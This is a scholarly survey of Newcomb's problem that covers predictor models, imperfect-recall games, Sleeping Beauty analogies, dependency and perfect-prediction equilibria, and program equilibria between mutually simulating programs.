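The forum post *How to formalize predictors* proposes that a predictor may "sample" the player's decision at any information set. It then adds the sampled decision to that information set as an extra decision point and removes the predictor from the game. In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses first as the simulation, which settles whether the opaque box is full, and then as the real person. If she one-boxes with probability p at each point, there are four possible paths.

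| Simulated choice | Real choice | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | p² | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | p × (1 − p) | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | (1 − p) × p | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

The expected payoff is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1. The squared terms cancel because the two decisions contribute separately: the first is worth $1,000,000 if it is one-boxing, and the second is worth $1,000 if it is two-boxing. The agent therefore has no use for the driver's randomising.

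A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation as advice about planning before the simulation runs, for the same reason she would make a visible commitment. But she need not yet agree that someone who first thinks about the problem with the boxes in front of her should follow it.

### What the predictor learns from a coin toss

Suppose the agent decides by tossing a coin. *How to formalize predictors* distinguishes three things the predictor might learn. It might learn that she is equally likely to take one box or two. It might learn the result of a separate toss, as if a copy of her had tossed its own coin. Or it might learn the result of the toss she will actually make.

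Her expected payoff is the same whether the predictor has a fresh sample or the actual result. For a fair coin it is $500,500, but the predictor with a fresh sample is right only half the time, and all four payoffs in the table are equally likely. The predictor with the actual result is always right, so she gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

If the predictor learns the odds, her best strategy depends on the rule it applies to them. If it fills the box with probability p, where p is her chance of one-boxing, the formula above applies again. If it fills the box whenever she is at least as likely to one-box as to two-box, she has a reason to toss a fair coin. The box is then certain to be full and she takes the extra $1,000 half the time, so her expected payoff is $1,000,500. Nozick's treatment of random choosers is also a rule about odds, and under that rule she does best to one-box with certainty.

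Another rule is to fill the box unless two-boxing is certain. For any p above zero, the agent then expects

1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p).

One-boxing with probability 0.01 is worth $1,000,990, and doing so with probability 0.001 is worth $1,000,999. She can always do better by making the probability smaller, but at zero the box is empty and she gets $1,000, so no strategy is best.

The post rejects the odds model partly for this reason, and partly because the game tree becomes unreasonably large when the predictor can respond differently to every probability. It rejects the actual-result model because the predictor would have to foresee every source of randomness the agent might use, not just her thinking, so only the fresh-sample model remains.

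These are reasons of convenience, and commenters object to them in several replies to the post. One asks why the size of a tree should matter to what an agent ought to do, and adds that a theory can rank the available options correctly even where none is best. Another thinks the answer depends on the predictor's powers, because a predictor that reads only minds can't know how a coin will land, but one that can calculate the movements of the hand and the air can. The second reply seems right, since each model describes a possible predictor and Newcomb's story doesn't specify which one the agent faces. The three models are equivalent for an agent who never randomises.

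The post's author also points out that a predictor can take many samples and so come close to knowing the odds without needing infinite precision. Suppose it runs ten copies and fills the box unless all ten take both boxes. The expected payoff is

1,000,000 × (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) + 1,000(1 − p),

and this does have a maximum, about $1,000,323, at p of roughly 0.64. With a hundred copies the best p is about 0.11, worth about $1,000,881. As the number of copies grows, the best p approaches zero and its value approaches $1,001,000. A finite number of simulations always leaves the agent a best strategy, and it is only the infinitely discerning predictor that takes it away.

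### A causal argument for one-boxing

The simulation also gives CDT something to say to an agent who is already standing before the boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, and Neal make the same calculation. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is

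0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one box, and does so without treating the choice as evidence of anything. Neal observes that there are two of "you", so the two gains of $499,500 add up to $999,000, the difference in payoff between both taking one box and both taking two.

The argument works only if the agent thinks she may be the simulation and, if she is, cares what the real agent receives.

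One-boxing can be better even if her probability of being the simulation is far below 1/2. If that probability is s, one-boxing is better whenever s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, which is true for any s above 1/1,001. A defender of two-boxing has to argue that she can practically rule out being the simulation.

If simulated people had no experiences, she could infer from her own experience that she is real. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. He says that anyone who thinks a simulation would lack experience should treat a simulating predictor like one that relies on statistical patterns, in which case he recommends taking both boxes.

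It is also unclear whether such a simulation could be built. The predictor would have to measure the agent's brain in great detail and reproduce the room she deliberates in, and under quantum theory, a physical state cannot be copied perfectly. Neal thinks it is probably possible in principle to create a conscious being very similar to the agent. For some people, though, he thinks this being would often choose differently from the original, because a decision can depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind. This problem doesn't arise for a program running on an ordinary digital computer, because its state can be copied exactly.

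The two situations must also be indistinguishable to the agent, not just similar. Suppose the real room has a clock that the simulation leaves out, and she knows this. Her two decision points then belong to different information sets, so she can plan to take one box when she sees no clock and both when she sees one. The predictor wrongly predicts that she will take one box, and she leaves with $1,001,000.

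A two-boxer may reply that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because Nozick's agent knows the contents of the box are already settled and an agent who might be the simulation doesn't. Neal concedes that one can read the problem this way, but he maintains that almost perfectly accurate predictions would then be impossible. The reply has some force, since the causal argument works by giving the agent a chance of influencing the contents. In the earlier game, the suspicion that the predictor might come back and change the contents also gave the agent such a chance.

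Cooper and colleagues tentatively suggest a more ambitious idea, which doesn't require the agent to suppose that any simulation takes place. She may have reason to identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, in which case the forecast itself would count as a copy of her. But a forecast written on a card after a questionnaire doesn't deliberate, and it is hard to see how someone weighing two arguments could seriously wonder whether she is the card.

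A simulated agent may not care what the real agent gets, since she presumably ceases to exist soon after choosing and never spends the money. If she doesn't care, she should decide as though she were real, because if she is simulated, her choice affects nothing she cares about. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one. But again, a little concern is enough to change CDT's recommendation. At s = 1/2, it favors one-boxing if she values a dollar for the real agent more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

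Neal doubts that total indifference is coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone with no concern for a being who thinks almost exactly as she does would have to be unconcerned about her own future. But a person's future self will remember her and carry on her projects, and an egoist can care about that continuation without caring about everyone who resembles her. Neal also stipulates, in setting out Newcomb's problem, that participants don't base their choices on what other participants receive. He can keep that stipulation only if he counts the simulation and the real agent as the same participant.

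The one-player tree assumes that the simulation cares about the real agent's payoff, because it attaches a single payoff to each complete path and assigns both decision points to one player. If the simulation cared only about itself, the tree would need two players with different payoffs. The tree fits better with Isbell's older interpretation of imperfect recall, in which the "player" is an organisation whose members act at different times, can't communicate, and all want the same thing.

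### A less accurate predictor and Sleeping Beauty

The probability that the agent should assign to being the simulation becomes controversial when the predictor doesn't always run one. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. It could achieve this accuracy by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Ex ante, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

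The agent decides once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss and make her forget any earlier waking. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, because she was sure to wake at least once and has learned nothing. "Thirders" say 1/3, because a third of the wakings in a long series of experiments follow heads. For Newcomb's agent, the probability of being the simulation is 1/4 on the halfer view and 1/3 on the thirder view.

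With the usual prizes, CDT recommends one-boxing to both thirders and halfers. Their choices differ if the transparent box holds $400,000. One-boxing is still better ex ante, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. A thirder who follows CDT compares one third of $1,000,000 (about $333,000) with two thirds of $400,000 (about $267,000) and takes one box. A halfer compares one quarter of $1,000,000 ($250,000) with three quarters of $400,000 ($300,000) and takes both.

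This agrees with a general result in Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). In additive games, where the payoffs from separate decisions add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her ex ante expected payoff, but a halfer sometimes does not. Conitzer doesn't think this settles which beliefs are correct, because an agent can act oddly for reasons unrelated to her beliefs.

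Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown how a halfer can lose money. At every waking she is offered a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. She thinks the bet is favourable each time, but she accepts it twice after tails, so over the whole experiment she is equally likely to win $1.10 or lose $2. A halfer who follows EDT declines the bet, because she reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every waking. She also takes one box in the game with $400,000. Whether a halfer loses money therefore depends on which decision theory she follows.

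### Several simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and go with the majority. Neal analyses the case of three, with the variation between them coming entirely from the agent's deliberate randomising. If she one-boxes with probability p, at least two of the three simulations do so with probability 3p² − 2p³, and her expected payoff is

1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p).

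The maximum is at p = 0.99983, not at p = 1. If the real agent very occasionally takes both boxes, she gains $1,000 each time, and two of the simulations are extremely unlikely to take both boxes in the same game. This improves on always one-boxing by eight cents on average. Neal argues that the result refutes the idea that the real and simulated agents should regard themselves as one person who must always make the same choice, because the gain comes from their sometimes choosing differently.

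The agent in the middle of deciding can reach the same answer. She is real with probability 1/4 and a simulation with probability 3/4. As a simulation, she affects the majority only if the other two are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her expected gain from taking one box instead of both is therefore

0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 0.25 × 1,000.

This is zero at p = 0.99983, so she is content to let chance decide at those odds. At a slightly higher p she would prefer to take both boxes, and at a slightly lower one she would prefer to take only one, so her deliberation returns to the same value.

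But the formula gives a second stable answer that is much worse. If p is zero, the other simulations all take both boxes, so one dissenting simulation can't change the majority. One-boxing then gains the agent nothing if she is simulated and costs her $1,000 if she is real. If she expects all her copies to take both boxes and treats their choices as beyond her influence, she should take both as well, and she will end up with $1,000. With three simulations, CDT therefore permits the best strategy but doesn't require it.

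Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 that this pattern is general, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) report in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. They compare three standards for a strategy in a one-player game:

- It is ex ante optimal if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff at the start.
- It passes the evidential test if the player never wants to change what she does at an information set, assuming that she makes the same change at every point in it. The beliefs that go with this test generalise halfing.
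- It passes the causal test if she never wants to change her action at the present point, assuming that she acts as planned at all others. The beliefs that go with this test generalise thirding.

Every ex ante optimal strategy passes the evidential test, and every strategy that passes the evidential test passes the causal one. Neither statement holds in reverse. Two-boxing against three simulations passes the causal test but fails the evidential one, because the evidential test considers all the agent's copies changing together, which could fill the box. In a game with only one information set, every strategy that passes the evidential test is also ex ante optimal, but this may not hold in games with more. Tewolde and colleagues give a game with two information sets in which a strategy worth 1 passes the evidential test even though the best strategy is worth 5/4, because the player can reach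 the better one only by changing her behaviour at both sets at once.

### Which predictors can become decision points

Not every predictor works by simulation, so Cooper and colleagues ask when we can treat one as if it did. They describe the predictor, or anything else whose behaviour depends on the agent's, by a function F(p), the probability that it acts in a certain way if the agent acts that way with probability p.

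In their example, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must decide twice with her memory erased in between and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Suppose Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will do so on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora isn't simulating anybody, but she behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her, three for each of Theodora's decisions, and assign probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

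Such an exact translation exists only when F is a polynomial of a particular kind. No finite number of simulations reproduces F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), for example. But if F is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes, and their best strategies converge on best strategies for the original problem. If F is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can assign self-locating beliefs directly, and every ex ante optimal strategy then passes the causal test.

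The method fails when F is discontinuous. They show that in some discontinuous cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT agree with the ex ante optimum every time. The rule "fill unless two-boxing is certain" is discontinuous in this way, though in that case no ex ante optimum exists. They also assume that chance operates independently at each decision once the strategies are fixed, and they show that they can't drop this assumption. A predictor that foresees the actual result of the agent's coin toss violates it, because the copy's toss would always match hers. Of the three models, then, only the fresh sample fits the method without further conditions.

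The ex ante optimum that CDT is supposed to reach is itself open to challenge. Cooper and colleagues define it evidentially, so it counts every way the environment depends on the agent's strategy, including ways that aren't causal. They note that if a predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, a follower of CDT who makes her plan at any time after that will still plan to take both boxes. She could accept all their theorems and deny that she had any reason to want the beliefs that would make her one-box.

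A game can also remain hard to solve after the predictor is removed. When the player remembers everything, a computer can quickly find the best strategy in a one-player game. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall, just deciding whether some strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard, even in games with a single information set. This means that with every known method, computing time grows explosively as games get larger. Strategies that pass the causal test are probably easier to find, because they correspond to points where no small shift in the probabilities improves the payoff to a first approximation. A program can search for these points by making small changes that raise the payoff. But finding one is still as hard as a class of search problems with no known fast general method.

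The difficulty doesn't arise for Newcomb's problem with one simulation, where p = 1 is obvious. It could matter for software. Tewolde and colleagues mention an AI agent that others run in simulation to check that it will behave in a trustworthy way once deployed. In their example, the deployed copy has no access to what the simulated copy saw.

The translation works most cleanly when the predictor follows a fixed rule. A predictor with its own aims remains a player, so the game has several players, at least one with imperfect recall. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, extend the complexity analysis to such games, using separate equilibrium concepts based on EDT and CDT. In these games, an ordinary Nash equilibrium may not exist when players randomise separately at each decision. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*,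 restore existence by extending the rule that justified the driver's plan to several players. Under this rule, a player considers changing one action while everything else, including her other decisions, stays the same.

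## The claim that game theory needs different equilibrium concepts

Standard equilibrium analysis recommends two-boxing because it holds the forecast fixed while the agent considers a different choice. Some authors keep the players, moves and utilities of ordinary game theory but drop that assumption. Others keep it but enlarge the game so that one player can respond to another's plans. Both groups usually test their ideas on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, describes as a two-sided Newcomb's problem, since each player is also the other's predictor. With the payoffs he uses, and Ann's listed first, the game is:

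| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2; 2 | 0; 3 |
| Ann defects | 3; 0 | 1; 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Defecting is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

But suppose Ann thinks Bob is more likely to cooperate if she does. Let d be his probability of cooperating given that she cooperates, minus his probability of cooperating given that she defects. By cooperating, she then loses 1 and gains 2 × d on average, so cooperating is better if d is above one half. If Bob makes the same choice as Ann with probability r, whichever she makes, then d = 2r − 1 and r has to be above 0.75. In Newcomb's problem, a much weaker link between choice and prediction is enough to make one-boxing better, because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times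 as large as the one in the transparent box.

For a follower of EDT, any statistical link of that strength is enough. Authors who want cooperation to be an equilibrium must also explain where the link comes from and why Ann may rely on it.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn defended two-boxing for more than twenty years before he changed his mind. One of his doubts came from a version of Newcomb's problem played once a day for a hundred days. If two-boxing is the only rational choice on day 100, nothing the agent does on day 99 can improve the outcome of day 100, so she should take both boxes on day 99 too, and so on back to day 1. She ends up with $100,000 instead of $100 million, which Spohn found absurd.

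His alternative begins with a joint probability distribution over both players' acts. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that has positive probability maximises expected utility conditional on that act. For Ann, this means that if a has positive probability, then for every alternative a′,

Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b),

where b runs over Bob's acts. The same must hold for Bob. Aumann's correlated equilibrium also allows linked acts, but it uses the same probabilities on both sides of the inequality, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma only mutual defection passes his test.

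If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's act given that Ann defects is undefined. Spohn therefore defines a dependency equilibrium as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every combination of acts has some positive probability. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) keeps this definition for the same reason. Suppose that both players cooperate with a probability of almost 0.99, that both defect with a probability of almost 0.01, and that the mixed outcomes are extremely rare. Ann can then expect about 2 given that she cooperates and about 1 given that she defects. If the probability of mutual defection shrinks towards zero and the mixed outcomes become rare even faster, a defector still almost always meets a defector. The limit is certain cooperation by both players, which is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

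There are also mixed equilibria. If Ann cooperates and defects with positive probability, the two acts must be equally good for her, so d must be one half. In one such equilibrium, both players cooperate 37.5% of the time, both defect 37.5% of the time, and each of the other two outcomes occurs 12.5% of the time. Bob then cooperates with probability 0.75 when Ann does and 0.25 when she doesn't, and each player's expected payoff is 1.5. Similar equilibria exist for every overall rate of cooperation x between 0 and 1, with an expected payoff of 1 + x for each player.

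Other dependency equilibria are better for one player than for the other. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: both cooperate, both defect, or Ann alone defects. Ann's expected payoff is then 2 whether she cooperates or defects, and Bob's is 1 whether he cooperates or defects, so this is also a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium of this game, so Spohn thinks rational players would select it.

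### What could link the players' choices

When Spohn first thought of these equilibria in 1982, he dismissed them as nonsense. They seemed to require a causal loop, with Ann's act depending on Bob's and Bob's on hers. He later argued that the acts could be linked through a common cause. In his account, a person's decision is a whole state of belief, desire and intention, which causes her act and can have other effects too.

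He explains this with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and she can foresee this, so it seems she can't sincerely intend to. Spohn replies that before midnight she can decide to drink and not to reconsider. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and it is worth making because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness.

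Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's decision comes before the forecast and influences it, then deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill the box, and CDT itself recommends that decision. To show how this differs from ordinary evidential reasoning, he changes the smoking example so that the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking, in which case it would be better not to have the desire. One-boxing is rational if the predictor responds to the decision itself, but if it responds to some hidden cause of the decision, as Ellery Eells supposed in 1982, two-boxing is still right.

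As Spohn acknowledges, the argument is least convincing when the agent first hears of the problem with the boxes in front of her. He suggests that she may discover that she was committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational. Such a commitment might be like the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without ever having considered the matter. But that belief follows from other things they know about polar bears, whereas the commitment follows from the agent's rationality only if rationality requires one-boxing, which the argument was supposed to establish. An agent who was undecided when the predictor made its forecast also cannot now choose to have decided earlier. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes in favor of one-boxing, but it adds non-causal knowledge to a Bayes net instead of relying on an early decision.

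The Prisoner's Dilemma requires a stronger assumption, that each player's decision influences the other's even if they sit in separate cells and can't communicate. In an imaginary dialogue, Spohn asks why people shouldn't be entangled if photons can be. His opponent asks why Ann shouldn't break the link and defect while Bob cooperates, which Spohn calls the hardest question. In the toxin puzzle, someone who wasn't firmly committed would lose the $10,000, whereas Ann's defection seems to harm only Bob. Spohn retreats to the claim that one *may* represent the players as linked, and no longer insists that cooperation is the only rational choice.

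That leaves the link unexplained. Physicists have measurements that support entanglement between photons. To justify cooperating, Ann would likewise need evidence that her choice and Bob's are connected strongly enough to put d above one half. People who have studied the same arguments may well reason alike to that degree, but the definition of a dependency equilibrium doesn't imply that they do.

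### Too many equilibria

Spohn's definition admits more equilibria in Newcomb's problem than a one-boxer would want. He considers the game theorists Reinhard Selten and Ulrike Leopold's version of the game with the hidden forecast. Besides the Nash equilibrium, "predict two, take two", this version has a dependency equilibrium at "predict one, take one", but also a dependency equilibrium in which the predictor forecasts "one" and the agent takes both boxes.

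In that last equilibrium, the agent collects $1,001,000 and the predictor is always wrong. This counts as a dependency equilibrium because the definition lets the conditional probabilities be anything. They may imply that if the predictor forecast "two", the agent would almost certainly take one box, so the predictor couldn't improve its record by changing its forecast. A dependency equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate predictor, and one has to add accuracy as a further condition, as Neal did for the original problem.

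The number of equilibria grows quickly with the size of the game. Spohn wrote that computing them "seems to be a messy business" and that he had no well-developed theory to offer. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, began to develop one. They express the condition that a player's acts be equally good as a set of polynomial equations, and call the set of solutions the Spohn variety. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, but the Spohn variety has many dimensions. For two players with two options each, it is a curve, like the family of equilibria with payoffs 1 + x. For two players with ten options each, the paper's formula gives 81 dimensions. Not every point is an equilibrium, since some solutions contain negative or complex numbers instead of probabilities.

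Spohn thought it obvious that every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also a dependency equilibrium. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proves that every Nash equilibrium lies on the Spohn variety, but it uses an extra condition about acts with probability zero to show that a Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

Dependency equilibrium allows cooperation but doesn't determine its terms. Spohn showed that any definite combination of acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends this to games with private information, where any Pareto improvement on a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off) qualifies. If a buyer and a seller can split a gain of $100 any way they like, and get nothing if they fail to agree, every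 split is a dependency equilibrium.

Spohn would leave the choice among equilibria to bargaining theory, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* confirms that a standard bargaining solution is always one of these equilibria, provided the players fall back on a Nash equilibrium if they disagree. Another approach is to use a graph to specify which players' acts may depend on which others'. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* studies the resulting *conditional independence equilibria*. The graph leaves fewer equilibria, but someone has to supply it. If it has no links, only Nash equilibria remain.

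*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to agents that learn while interacting. Its "embedded equilibrium" was inspired by Spohn's dependency equilibria, and a version with a shared signal can reproduce all of them. In this setting, agents could form their beliefs about how others' behaviour varies with their own from experience, instead of having the theorist stipulate them. Whether they would come to believe in a link strong enough for cooperation depends on the other agents.

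### Perfect prediction in matrices

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a simpler argument for cooperation in 1983. If the game looks the same to both players and has a rational answer, both will reach that answer. They will then either both cooperate or both defect, and since mutual cooperation is better for each of them, both should cooperate. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick. The players also act alike when both defect, and the argument doesn't apply when their positions differ.

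*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends Hofstadter's idea to games without that symmetry, using the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's account of prediction. The players don't randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes. In every possible world, they are rational and predict one another correctly. So if Ann had chosen differently, Bob would have foreseen it and still acted rationally.

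Fourny's solution is found by repeatedly eliminating outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating guarantees a player only 0, but defecting guarantees 1. A player who foresaw getting less than 1 would have defected instead, so an outcome that gives either player less than 1 can't be one they both foresaw. This eliminates the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. Cooperating now guarantees 2 and defecting still guarantees 1, so the same reasoning eliminates mutual defection. Only mutual cooperation remains. Fourny calls an outcome that survives this process a *perfectly transparent equilibrium*.

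The procedure works in the same way on a larger game that he gives:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6; 8 | 1; 2 | 4; 4 |
| Centre | 3; 1 | 0; 7 | 2; 3 |
| Bottom | 7; 0 | 8; 5 | 5; 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is bottom-right, with payoffs of 5 and 6. The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing the bottom row, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing the right column, so only top-left, bottom-middle and bottom-right remain after the first round of elimination. Among these, the row player can guarantee 6 by choosing the top row, and the column player can guarantee 8 by choosing the left column. Only top-left gives both players at least these payoffs, and both prefer it to the Nash equilibrium.

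Fourny proves that a game has at most one perfectly transparent equilibrium and that any such equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. This avoids having too many equilibria, but some games have none. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the two lowest payoffs swapped, so that mutual defection pays 0 and cooperating with a defector pays 1. The first round eliminates mutual defection. In the second round, defecting guarantees 3, since the only remaining possibility is that the other player cooperates. Both players now require at least 3, but no outcome gives both of them that much, so the procedure eliminates all the remaining outcomes.

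### Perfect prediction in game trees

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) proves more for games played in sequence. Suppose Ann moves first, and if she defects, the game ends and both players get 1. If she cooperates, Bob sees this and either cooperates, which gives them 2 each, or defects, which gives him 3 and her 0. (These payoffs are each one higher than in the paper's example, to match the Prisoner's Dilemma above.) In the standard analysis, Bob would defect if Ann cooperated, so she defects.

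Fourny and colleagues use two principles. They discard an outcome if a player on the way to it could have guaranteed herself more by taking another branch (*preemption*), and they assume that a player takes a branch once every remaining outcome in it is better for her than any in the other branches (*rational choice*). The outcome in which Bob exploits Ann's cooperation is preempted, because if she foresaw it, she would defect and get 1 instead of 0. Ann can then get 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. Bob cooperates too, because defecting would contradict the foresight that led her to trust him.

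They prove that every finite game of this kind has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium and that it is Pareto-optimal. The theorem assumes that players always see the earlier moves, that chance plays no part, and that nobody is indifferent between outcomes. In one example, two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot of money or leave it for the other. Under standard theory, the first player takes it immediately and gets 1. Under perfect prediction, both players leave it until the last move, when the first player gets 5.

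But Pareto optimality doesn't make the outcome good for everyone. Suppose Bob also has a choice after Ann defects, so that the game has all four outcomes of the matrix. The outcome where she cooperates and he defects is again preempted, since it gives her 0 and defecting guarantees her at least 1. Cooperating now guarantees her 2, which preempts mutual defection. If she defects, Bob can then only cooperate, so defecting guarantees her 3, which preempts mutual cooperation. That leaves only the outcome where Ann defects and Bob cooperates, which gives her 3 and him 0.

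Bob sees that Ann has defected and could raise his payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. According to the theory, he shouldn't, because if he had been going to defect, she would have foreseen it and cooperated. Fourny and colleagues note that their equilibrium isn't always a Pareto improvement on the standard one, and here it leaves Bob worse off than the standard result of 1 each. He acts as though his present choice could have prevented a move he has already seen. Someone drawn to one-boxing because one-boxers end up with more money may find that hard to accept.

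Fourny uses subjunctive conditionals, as CDT does, but he holds that if the agent had chosen differently, the forecast would have been different too. He doesn't regard this approach as a form of EDT. He calls Newcomb's problem underspecified because the story leaves open what the forecast would have been. To show that such a dependence needs no causal influence, he cites entangled particles, for which a different measurement on one side would have coincided with a different result on the other.

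A causal decision theorist will reply that the story does settle the question, since the contents of the box would have been the same whatever the player chose. Fourny can reject this reading of the conditional, but his theorems don't show that it is wrong, since they assume the other reading. He says that players need only *believe* in perfect prediction for his equilibrium to result. The theorems therefore show what players with that belief would do, but not whether someone facing a predictor that is right 90% of the time should hold it.

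### Players whose intentions may leak

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass assume much less than perfect prediction. Their players are *translucent*, meaning that a player who considers switching to another act thinks the others may detect her intention and respond. Fourny regards this as a weaker way of dropping the assumption that others' behaviour stays fixed.

Suppose Ann thinks that Bob plans to cooperate with probability q. If she intends to defect, he will find out with probability ℓ and defect too. Her expected payoffs are

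cooperating: 2 × q

defecting: ℓ × 1 + (1 − ℓ) × (1 + 2 × q) = 1 + 2 × q × (1 − ℓ).

Cooperating is better if q × ℓ is above one half. If she is sure that Bob plans to cooperate, the leak probability has to be above 50%. If she gives his cooperation a probability of 0.8, it has to be above 62.5%, and if she thinks he is more likely to defect than to cooperate, no leak probability is high enough. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a leak probability above one third is enough if she is sure that Bob plans to cooperate.

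People do reveal what they will do through their faces, voices and hesitations, which explains the link between the players. But these signs help only if Bob notices them before he acts. They are then an ordinary causal influence on him, which CDT takes into account and Newcomb's problem rules out.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can be completely transparent. In a game that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an act. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. DiGiovanni's example, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, is fragile. If two programmers both write this program but one adds a comment or an extra space, their programs defect against each other.

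Later programs respond to what the opponent would do instead of how its code is written. If two programs simply simulate each other, each simulation starts another and neither program ever acts. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulating the opponent's play against it and copying the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies this, so both players cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written differently and use different values of e.

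If Bob submitted a program that always defects, Ann's program would cooperate only with probability e. His expected payoff would be 1 + 2e, which is 1.02 for e = 0.01, instead of the 2 he gets when both programs cooperate. If his program cooperates, the probability that hers does rises from e to 1, so cooperating is best for him if e is below one half.

In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied other programs, which cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. Each program's choice depends on the other's, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two such programs cooperate, even if their code differs. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, both programs would find a proof and cooperate,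 so it would be true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, so they cooperate.

A game can have many program equilibria too. Suppose Ann's program cooperates with Bob's 60% of the time, Bob's always cooperates with Ann's, and each defects against any other program. Ann's expected payoff is then 2.4 and Bob's is 1.2. Neither would gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would defect and leave them with at most 1. So having many equilibria isn't a problem specific to Spohn's concept, although program equilibrium does explain how each player's act depends on the other's.

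### Paying to simulate another player

Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player may give up some payoff to simulate another and learn what the other will do. Simulation is worthless in the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma, because Ann does best to defect whatever she learns. It can help in the game where she moves first and both players get 1 if she defects.

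Let c be the cost to Ann of simulating Bob, and y the probability that he would repay her cooperation. If she cooperates without checking, she expects 2 × y. If she simulates him and cooperates only when she finds that he will, she expects 2 × y + (1 − y) − c. The two are equally good for her when y = 1 − c. If she does each half the time, Bob expects 2 whether he cooperates or defects, since defecting gets him 3 if she hasn't checked and 1 if she has. So if c = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which Bob is trustworthy 90% of the time, Ann expects 1.8, and Bob expects 2. Both do better than the 1 they get without simulation. The cost has to be below one half, or Ann would rather defect. She can't check every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always cooperate and she would do better by not checking.

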